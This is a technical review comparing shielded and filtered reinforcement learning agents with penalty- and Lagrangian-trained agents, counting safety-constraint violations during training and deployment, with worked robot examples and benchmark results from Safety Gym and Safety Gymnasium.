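# Shielded and penalty-trained reinforcement learning agents compared on safety violations during training and deployment

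## What shields, filters and penalties do, and how violations are counted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical score for the outcome, called the reward. Over many episodes, each a run from a starting state to some end, it learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent must balance exploration (trying new actions to find out what they do) with exploitation (using the actions that have worked best so far).

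A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, and it will try unsafe ones unless something prevents it. Researchers have two main remedies. One is a mechanism between the agent and the environment that stops unsafe actions before they happen. This mechanism is called a shield in discrete tasks, such as moving about a grid, and a safety filter in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as torque or speed. The other remedy is to let the agent take any action but reduce its reward when it breaks a safety constraint, so that it learns to stop. An agent trained this way is called a penalty-trained agent. A violation is a time step, or in some studies a whole episode, in which the system breaks the constraint, and the comparison between the two remedies depends a good deal on which of these a study counts.

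### The constrained problem

The standard model of the learning task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

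Nothing in this model marks an outcome as forbidden. The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, which in the simplest case equals 1 on a step where the robot touches a hazard and 0 on every other step, together with a cost limit d. Writing R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cumulative cost, the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

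Any cost limit above zero allows some violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks. They set limits of 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on the tasks that cap a running robot's speed. If each costly step counts as 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode for as long as the agent runs.

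### Penalties, fixed and adjusted

The simplest penalty-trained agent learns from a modified reward:

r − βc

The designer picks the weight β beforehand. A weight that is too small lets the agent commit violations to gain reward, and one that is too large makes it give up return it could have earned safely. The right value is hard to guess. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and the weight that brought cost down to a given limit varied across tasks and, within a task, across limits.

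Lagrangian methods search for the weight during training. They replace the constrained problem with a single objective, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), in which λ is the multiplier. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the best policy for this objective is also the best policy for the reward r − λc. A Lagrangian agent is therefore a fixed-penalty agent whose β moves. After each round of training the algorithm compares the cost it measured with the limit and applies the update:

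λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus. Spoor and colleagues used a starting multiplier of 1.0 and a step size of 0.035. With a limit of 25, an average episode cost of 45 raises λ by 0.035 × 20 to 1.7, which increases the penalty for violations. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 1.35. If the agent stays under the limit for long enough, λ reaches 0 and the penalty disappears. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes the rule as an idealised template, since practical algorithms use sampled estimates of cost and may change the optimiser or the update schedule.

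The rule is known to overshoot because the multiplier λ accumulates past excess. It keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even when cost is already falling fast. By the time cost reaches the limit, the penalty is too heavy, so the agent becomes overly cautious, λ falls, and violations return. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified the update as integral control, which is prone to overshoot, and added terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change. The problem remains, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the multiplier to damp the oscillation. When Spoor and colleagues set a limit of 10 on a task where a robot steers to a goal among hazards, the plain update finished training at an average cost of 9.06,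 while a version of the improved update with its rate-of-change term switched off finished at 27.47. They conclude that Lagrangian methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design".

The other common baseline is constrained policy optimization (CPO). *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an extension of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update may move the policy. At each update, CPO looks for the small policy change that most increases return while keeping estimated cost within its limit. It has no slowly changing multiplier to tune. CPO is not strictly a penalty method, but it belongs with penalty methods in this comparison because the agent can still execute any action and the cost estimates come from costs it has already incurred.

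### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield acts directly on the agent's actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions, and requires that an action already in the set go through unchanged. Safety filters work the same way, but according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), engineers compute a shield on a finite abstraction of the task and define a filter directly on the original, often continuous states.

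Whether an action is allowed must depend on more than the next step. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. The mechanism must therefore keep the system in states from which it can always remain safe, and reject any action that might lead out of them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a verification function that may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

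Krasowski and colleagues sort the mechanisms by how they change the agent's action. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Suppose a delivery robot is on a narrow path with a drop to its left, and steering left would take it over the edge. It can steer 30 degrees left, go straight, or steer 30 degrees right, and its current policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the probability that the robot ends up executing each action.

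| Mechanism | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement, with "right" as the fixed fallback | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Replacement, with a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

All four mechanisms prevent the fall, but they leave the agent with different experience to learn from. Masking rescales the policy and preserves its 3 to 2 preference for going straight over steering right. Projection moves all the blocked probability to the safe action closest to the danger, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that in continuous tasks this makes the agent over-explore the boundary of the safe set. Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions, which is available for steering angles but not for many discrete action sets.

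When a filter replaces or projects an action, the learning algorithm can attach the resulting reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. In the robot's case, the reward can go to "left", which it proposed, or "straight", which it executed. The algorithm can also deduct a correction penalty from the reward when the filter has to change a proposal. Unlike the cost in a constrained problem, this penalty applies even though the robot hasn't fallen.

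In continuous control the usual form of projection is the barrier filter. It relies on a control barrier function h, a function of the state whose value is non-negative where the system is safe. If the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u under action u, and the agent proposes action a, the filter solves:

minimise ‖u − a‖² over u, subject to ∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of h. Because α is increasing and equals zero at zero, h may fall quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. The form above is the usual one, but Krasowski and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which would force h to grow everywhere inside the safe set.

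For a robot approaching a wall, let h be the distance to the wall in metres, let the action be the approach speed, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The constraint then reduces to speed ≤ 0.5 × distance. At two metres, the filter allows a proposed speed of 0.6 metres per second but reduces a proposed 1.5 metres per second to 1.0. At the wall, it allows no forward speed. For systems of this form, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

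Shields and filters require prior knowledge that a penalty-trained agent does without. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the usual forms of this knowledge as a model of the dynamics, a predefined safe set, or an external supervisor. The safety guarantee is only as good as that knowledge, and designers sometimes ask for less than a full guarantee. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that use a model to compute the risk of every state and action before training starts, then mask the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent still committed a small number of violations. Violations should therefore be measured for shielded agents too, rather than assumed to be zero by definition.

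### What the studies count

Six quantities recur in the comparisons.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cumulative violations in training | All violating steps, or all violating episodes, from the first training step to the last |
| Share of steps in violation | Violating steps divided by all steps, over training or over a test |
| Final return | Average return at the end of training, or of the finished policy in separate test episodes |
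| Violations in a filter-on test | Violations by the trained agent with its shield or filter still running |
| Violations in a filter-off test | Violations by the same agent after the experimenters remove the shield or filter |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which the shield or filter changes the agent's action |

Studies measure final return differently. Spoor and colleagues average it over the last 5% of training, while Sootla and colleagues, in most of their experiments, save the policies and run each on 100 test trajectories. Return also doesn't measure safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a grid world with lava, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training.

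An intervention means that the agent proposed an unsafe action and the shield or filter caught it, so it does not count as a violation. Two agents can both have zero violations when tested with the filter on, even if the filter corrects one on 40% of steps and the other hardly ever. Only the intervention rate or a test with the filter off will show this difference. For a penalty-trained agent that has no filter, the ordinary test is already a filter-off test. Corrections can also reduce return. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield added at deployment may force safe but suboptimal behaviour in dangerous situations.

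However, intervention rates cannot be compared across mechanisms. A masked agent never proposes a forbidden action, so there are no corrections to count. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues instead report the average size of the safe action set relative to its size when the system is at rest. They also call this an intervention rate, but it measures something different from the share of corrected steps.

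### Within the limit, and violating often

Suppose two agents each run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode, and every step in contact with a hazard costs 1. The first agent avoids contact in 60 episodes and spends 60 steps in contact in each of the other 40, so its average cost is 40 × 60 / 100 = 24. The second agent spends 24 steps in contact in every episode, so its average is also 24. Both satisfy the constraint, and both are in violation on 2.4% of steps. The first touches a hazard in 40 episodes and the second in all 100, so neither would suit an engineer who needs a robot that never touches one. The second agent does better if violations are counted as episodes that exceed the limit of 25, because it has none and the first has 40.

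Trained agents can meet a cost limit on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues set a limit of 20 on a simulated navigation task and recorded costs during training. The CPO agent averaged 17.92, but its 90% quantile was 52, meaning that at least one episode in ten cost 52 or more. A Lagrangian version of TRPO averaged 19.21 with the same quantile. The limit was loose, since an agent with no constraint averaged 16.18, so the result shows how an average can hide costly episodes but reveals less about how well either method would work under a tighter limit. In a second experiment, on balancing a double pendulum, both methods learned policies that kept cost low from some starting positions and pursued reward from others, and the low-cost episodes offset the high-cost ones in the average.

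Penalties can target a stricter limit than one on average cost. Sootla and colleagues' method adds the unspent part of the episode's cost budget to the state the agent observes, and replaces the normal reward with a heavy penalty once the budget is used up. On the navigation task, its average cost was 0.19 and its 99% quantile was zero.

The cost limit d can also be set to zero. Oh and colleagues treat the requirement that failure never happen as this limiting case of a constrained problem. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations occur with probability zero. The difficulty is in the learning rule. With d = 0, the Lagrangian update adds η times the measured cost to the multiplier, so the multiplier rises with every violation and can never fall.

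## Why a learned penalty needs experienced violations and a shield does not

A penalty-trained agent learns what is dangerous from the violations it has experienced. Until it has experienced some, the penalty has no effect, however large its weight. A shield uses information its designer supplied beforehand, so it can block an unsafe action the first time the agent proposes it. This is the main theoretical reason to expect fewer training violations from shielded agents. The argument has exceptions, and a shield's usefulness depends on the quality of its information.

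### How a cost reaches the policy

Many penalty-trained agents learn by policy gradient. The agent runs a batch of N episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the actions taken in good episodes become more likely. Let Rᵢ and Cᵢ be the return and total cost of episode i, and let gᵢ be the parameter change that makes that episode's actions more likely. The update direction is:

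(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − λCᵢ) gᵢ

If the batch contains no violations, every Cᵢ is zero and λ drops out of the formula, so the update is the same as for an agent without a safety constraint. The multiplier doesn't rise either, because its update adds η(0 − d), which is negative or zero.

Practical algorithms usually replace Rᵢ and Cᵢ with advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form as the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. This replacement reduces noise but adds no information about dangers the agent has not yet encountered, because the algorithm estimates the cost advantage from the same sampled costs.

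Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the usual cost signal arrives only after a dangerous action, so the agent must collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate which actions lead to cost. They also argue that an agent that stopped violating constraints altogether would receive no more penalties and would lose its knowledge of the danger.

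Suppose an agent has improved to one violation per 1,000 episodes and learns from batches of 30. About 97% of its batches contain no violation, so their updates are based on reward alone. If the unsafe route yields more reward, these updates could push the agent back towards it. This should happen more slowly in algorithms that reuse stored experience, since past violations remain in the data for a while. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that use a neural network to assign a separate multiplier to each state. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network can lose valid penalties for states that are still hazardous.

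The penalty also takes time to build up. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

A penalty-trained agent has to commit some violations before it can learn from the penalty, but it does not have to commit one in every dangerous state. Its neural network shares parameters across states, so hitting one obstacle can make the agent less likely to drive at others.

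### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly. It can take a shortcut, which gives a reward of 1 but violates the constraint, or a safe detour, which gives a reward of 0.8. With a penalty of λ per violation, the shortcut's net reward is 1 − λ, so the detour is better once λ exceeds 0.2.

Let the multiplier λ start at 0, with a step size η of 0.02, a cost limit d of 0.01 and one update per trip. Assume for now that the robot keeps choosing each route half the time. The average cost is then 0.5 per trip, and each update raises λ by 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.0098 on average. After 20 trips λ is about 0.196, and the next trip takes it past 0.2. By then the robot has violated the constraint about 10 times. A shield that lists the shortcut as forbidden allows no violations, because the robot takes the detour from the first trip.

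A real learner would not stay at 50/50. While λ is below 0.2, the shortcut still gives more reward after the penalty, so learning moves the robot towards it. If the robot takes the shortcut every time, λ passes 0.2 after 11 trips and 11 violations. The number of violations is almost the same as at 50/50 because each one adds about 0.02 to λ, whatever the robot does in between, and ten of them add up to the 0.2 difference between the routes.

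The count depends on the settings. If the algorithm averages cost over 100 trips before each update, it still needs 21 updates at 50/50, but these take 2,100 trips, which include about 1,050 violations. A larger step size reduces the number of violations needed but makes the multiplier more likely to overshoot.

Designers can also start the multiplier high. At λ = 1.0, the starting value in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut is worth nothing after the penalty, but the robot has to take it once to learn this. It then prefers the detour, and each trip without a violation lowers λ by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. After about 4,100 such trips, the multiplier is back at 0.2 and the shortcut is as attractive as before. In the long run, the robot can take the shortcut on one trip in a hundred and still meet the limit. With d = 0, the multiplier never falls, so the robot in this simple example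 would eventually take only the detour, but only after enough violations to make it prefer that route.

### Violations that follow only sometimes

The example assumed that the shortcut always leads to a violation. If it instead does so with probability p, as when a ledge path usually holds but occasionally gives way, the robot takes the shortcut 1/p times on average before it receives any signal. The expected penalty for the shortcut also falls to λp, so the detour becomes better only when λ exceeds 0.2/p.

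At p = 0.01, a robot that always takes the shortcut has an average cost of 0.01. This equals the limit in the example, so the multiplier doesn't rise on average. In the table, the limit is therefore zero and the step size is still 0.02, with one update per trip.

| Chance of a violation per shortcut | Average shortcuts up to the first violation | Multiplier needed | Violations before λ reaches it | Average shortcuts before λ reaches it |
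|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

When violations are rarer, the robot must experience more of them to learn to avoid them, because each raises the multiplier by the same amount but the multiplier must reach a higher value. A designer can correct for this by giving a rare disaster more weight. If a violation counts as 100 instead of 1, then at p = 0.01 the multiplier needs to reach only 0.2, and a single violation raises it by 2. One violation is then enough, but the robot still cannot learn without experiencing one.

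A shield that rules out any possible violation needs no estimate of p. Oh and colleagues call an action safe only if every state that could follow it is safe, so the designer has to know that the ledge can give way but not how often. Shields that allow a small risk of violation do need an estimate of p.

### Zero as the cost limit

If the last few violations produce too little signal to learn from, penalty-trained agents should approach zero violations without staying there. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found this in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO). Average cost came down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but when the limit was zero, neither agent reached zero violations, even after converging.

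He et al. then tried negative limits, which no agent can satisfy. CPO reached zero violations at a limit of −1.0 but lost a lot of return, because its updates at that setting are based only on the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian did no better than with a limit of zero. They explain that a negative limit leaves the relative penalty at each update about the same. The update formula suggests another reason, which is that a negative limit raises λ even when the agent behaves safely, but λ multiplies a sampled cost that is zero in a batch without violations.

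### Violations in a simulator or in old data

Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so a team that trains a penalty agent entirely in simulation before putting the finished policy on a robot may not care how often the agent crashes during training. Much of the research uses only simulation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, for instance, tests its method in simulation and leaves real robots to future work. The agent still learns from violations, but their number matters only as an estimate of how many would occur if someone trained the same agent on hardware. That estimate may be wrong if the simulator leaves out a danger, which the agent would then first encounter in the real world.

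An agent can also learn from predicted violations. *SafeDreamer* (2023) applies a Lagrangian penalty to trajectories generated by a learned model of the environment, so the agent can drive into a predicted obstacle and receive a predicted cost. But the model has to learn from data which events incur a cost. If the data come from the agent's own experience, real violations still come first, though probably fewer of them. Logs of ten earlier trips along the shortcut could also teach a new robot to avoid it, because others have already committed the violations.

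### A known safe policy to start from

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can keep to its cost limit throughout training if it starts with a policy known to be safe. Their setting has finitely many states and actions. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it does know one policy whose expected cost per episode, c₀, is strictly below the limit d.

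Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. It adds a safety margin to each estimated cost that shrinks with the square root of this count, so it treats untried actions as costly until evidence shows otherwise. The agent follows the known policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the margin, falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. From then on, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return among those whose estimated cost, including the margin, is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks δ, no policy the agent runs exceeds the limit. The total return it loses relative to the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

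The argument from sampled costs doesn't apply to this algorithm, which doesn't treat the absence of observed cost as evidence of safety. But this caution can greatly delay exploration. If the delivery robot has the detour as its known safe policy, a limit of 0.01, ten million planned trips and δ = 0.01, then under Liu and colleagues' formulas it must take the detour about 3.9 million times before it can try anything else. With a limit of 0.5, it must take the detour about 1,550 times. The constants in these formulas come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would presumably use smaller margins.

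In this theorem, "zero violation" means that the expected cost of each episode's policy stays within the limit, which must be above zero. After its long series of detours, the robot in the example would start taking the shortcut on about one trip in 2,000, and each of those trips is a violation in the sense used elsewhere in this comparison. The theorem doesn't extend to a limit of zero because costs cannot be negative, so no policy could be strictly below that limit, and the bound on lost return, which has d − c₀ in its denominator, would be infinite.

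Liu and colleagues also study an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the safety limit it stays, but doesn't know the policy itself. They use a Lagrangian algorithm that starts with a stricter limit and relaxes it during learning. The agent exceeds the original limit in early episodes, but with high probability its total excess stays below a constant, however long training lasts. In this total, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Earlier algorithms in their comparison had bounds that grew with the square root of the number of episodes.

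How much this exception matters depends on whether a safe policy is available. A robot that can safely stand still has one, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists an initially feasible policy among the restrictive assumptions behind methods with formal guarantees. Stooke and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that must start within the limit, since a randomly initialised agent may start outside it.

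### Penalties charged before a violation

A designer can also define the cost so that it begins before anything goes wrong. Ma and colleagues do this with a safety index, a number that combines the robot's distance from an obstacle with the speed at which it is approaching. A simple version is:

index = 0.1 + (minimum safe distance − distance) + approach speed

Suppose the minimum safe distance is one metre. A robot three metres away and approaching at 2.5 metres per second has an index of 0.1 + (1 − 3) + 2.5 = 0.6. Ma and colleagues' constraint requires a positive index to fall by a set amount at every step, or at least return to zero. If the robot keeps its speed, the algorithm can penalise it while it is still two metres outside the danger zone. Their agents had no violations once training had converged. The method does not guarantee zero violations during training, when the agent is still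 learning how its actions change the index.

He and colleagues tried a cruder version, which penalizes the agent for every step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly learned a policy with no violations but earned poor return, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and satisfactory return. None of their other hand-written cost functions achieved both zero violations and good return, so they searched for one automatically. They began with 50 random cost functions, trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on each, kept the 10% with the fewest violations, and randomly changed these to produce the next generation. Agents trained with the resulting cost function added to the original one converged to zero violations, including on tasks and robots not used in the search. The search caused many simulated violations, since the first generation alone took 100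 training runs. Their result shows that a cost function can transfer what agents learned from violations in one task to another.

Correction penalties are the third way to charge early, and they require a filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract a multiple of the squared size of the correction:

reward − α‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

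The penalty is larger the further the agent's proposed action was from safety, but it doesn't prevent violations by itself. If the filter only calculates corrections and the robot carries out the original actions, the robot can still crash while it learns. If the filter also changes the actions, it prevents violations while the agent learns from the corrections.

These cases narrow the original claim. An agent needs to experience violations if it learns about danger only from its own costs and assumes an action is harmless until it has incurred a cost. With a simulator, a safe policy, an anticipatory cost or a filter, it can avoid some or all of the real violations. Each of these, like a shield, gives the agent information about danger that somebody had to obtain another way.

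### The knowledge a shield requires

Krasowski et al. require a conformant model for a hard guarantee, meaning a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. The model can be much simpler than the system, as long as it includes too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Without such a model, provably safe methods do not apply, but penalty-based and constrained methods still do. Krasowski et al. see high potential for these methods where unsafe actions do little damage. He et al. say the knowledge that safeguards usually require is unrealistic in practice.

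Computation can be an obstacle even when the rules are known. Building a shield from a temporal logic formula, which states requirements such as "never enter this area", takes time that grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, according to Krasowski and colleagues. The standard exact method for computing a continuous safety filter does not scale beyond six state dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. The Safety Gymnasium tasks in their experiments have 40 or more dimensions, so they used filters with a component learned in a simulator.

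Engineers also sometimes weaken the specification to make it achievable. In autonomous driving, they may require only that the car never cause a collision, which excludes collisions that other drivers make unavoidable. A study that counted every collision could then record violations by a shielded car even though its shield had worked as designed.

If the designer wrongly marks the shortcut as unsafe, the delivery robot loses 0.2 on every trip and never learns that the shortcut is safe. If the designer confuses the two routes and the detour is the dangerous one, the shield sends the robot into danger every time and stops it from trying the shortcut. A penalty-trained robot could correct either mistake from experience, but would commit some violations in doing so.

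### What a perfect filter guarantees

Some researchers have worried that a filter limits what an agent can learn even when the filter's information is correct. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter does not limit learning if it intervenes only when necessary.

They start from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Within the remaining states they take the largest set from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. This excludes the car that can no longer avoid the wall. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in the set. A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and meets two conditions:

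1. The action it returns, φ(s, a), is always safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The agent then learns in what Oh and colleagues call the filtered Markov decision process, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Its transitions and rewards are those of the corrected action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

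The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter and the environment's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. It also assumes some technical conditions, such as the safe set being closed and not empty.

The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses. The proof is by induction. Each episode starts in the safe set, and at every step the filter returns a safe action, which leads only to states in the set, so the agent never leaves it. The proof uses only the first condition on the filter.

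Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary tasks also converge in the filtered process, because it is a Markov decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. The existing convergence proofs still apply if their usual requirements are met, including that the agent explores enough under the actions it actually executes.

The best policy in the filtered process, run through the filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The value of a state is the return that the best policy can expect from it, and it satisfies an equation that looks one step ahead. For any estimate V of the later values, the two versions of that step are equal:

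max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)]

On the left, s′ is the state that follows the filtered action, and on the right it is the state that follows a. The two sides are equal because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and can return every safe action, so both maxima range over the same choices. Because γ is below 1, repeating this step brings any two estimates closer together, so only one set of values can satisfy the equation. The best values with the filter therefore equal the best values among safe policies. Similarly, a policy within ε of the best in the filtered process is within ε of the best safe policy once the filter has corrected its actions.

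Optimality depends on the second condition. A filter that blocks some safe actions still keeps the agent safe, but the maximum on the left then covers fewer choices and may be lower. Most practical filters block some safe actions because they accept only those they can verify. The theorem also describes only the limit of learning and not its rate, so it can't be used to predict whether a filtered agent will learn faster or slower than a penalty-trained one.

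The theorem's comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than a policy that is allowed some violations. In the delivery example, the best safe policy earns 0.8 per trip, while a Lagrangian robot with a limit of 0.01 can take the shortcut on 1% of trips and earn 0.802. This higher return doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Lagrangian robot solves a problem with a looser constraint.

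The guarantee covers the agent and its filter together, so Oh and colleagues recommend deploying both. The agent by itself may have learned nothing about safety. When a filter replaces the shortcut with the detour, the robot receives a reward of 0.8 whichever route it proposes, so it has no incentive to propose the detour. A policy that always proposes the shortcut is therefore optimal with the filter, but would violate the constraint on every trip without it. A correction penalty would give the robot a reason to propose the detour, because proposing the shortcut would then yield less than 0.8.

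## Violations by penalty-trained agents in benchmark suites

To measure how many violations a shield prevents, researchers need to know how many a similar agent commits without one. Most of these figures come from benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of simulated tasks with common scoring rules. In these suites, Lagrangian agents usually have far lower cost at the end of training than unconstrained agents, but they often commit many violations during training, and many of the trained policies still exceed the cost limit.

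### Safety Gym

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the goal as algorithms that are safe even while learning, such as one that lets a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without experiencing any. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built the suite from three simulated robots and three tasks, described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The robots are Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of targets, while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars or moving obstacles. With two densities of obstacles, this gives 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

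A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so an agent may act unsafely on up to 2.5% of steps. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so one that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps and still satisfied the constraint.

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. They preferred the cost rate to a count of cost above the limit because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They acknowledged that a bad start may barely affect the cost rate of a very long run, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

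The table shows their results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 tasks and three random seeds per task. All values are relative to PPO trained without a constraint.

| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
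| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian agents had removed about 98% of the excess cost, but over all of training they accumulated about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost. Some of that quarter was within the limit, because the cost rate counts all cost, not only the excess. CPO kept much more of the return, but also more than half of the excess cost. This contradicted the original CPO paper, which found CPO better at enforcing constraints than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors in its updates on these harder tasks. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original paper used, and they caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show any of the algorithms at its best.

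Some of the agents with low cost achieved very little. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5% of unconstrained PPO's. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot, so the difficulty was learning to do this safely.

### Final policies in Safety Gymnasium

Later benchmarks mostly dropped the cost rate. Many compare only the return and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does so in its main results. It moved Safety Gym to newer simulation software, added the Ant and Racecar robots, and included tasks that reward a robot for running fast but limit its speed. It was published with a library of 16 algorithms.

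The table counts the tasks on which each trained agent's average cost exceeded the limit in their results.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Speed tasks over the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 11 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |

The cost limit is easier to meet on the speed tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% relative to unconstrained PPO. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm met the limit on these tasks, but their figures include exceptions. The largest was TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid robot, with a cost 2.38 times the limit. The algorithms differed more on the navigation tasks, which are more random.

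PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, but on six of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of unconstrained PPO's reward. On CarButton, where a car must press the right buttons among moving obstacles, its final cost was about half the limit and its reward was 1% of PPO's. None of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than 8% of PPO's reward on that task.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

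Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's. This happens because the multiplier λ accumulates past excess cost, so it lags behind the current cost.

The cycle appears in a small model where the limit is 25, cost starts at 40, and a multiplier λ of 1 would hold cost steady. In each round of training, λ rises by 0.04 times the excess over the limit, or falls if cost is below the limit, and cost then changes by −10 × (λ − 1). The right-hand columns add a proportional term to the multiplier, equal to 0.05 times the current excess.

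| Round | λ, plain update | Cost | λ, with proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 40.4 | 1.64 | 30.2 |
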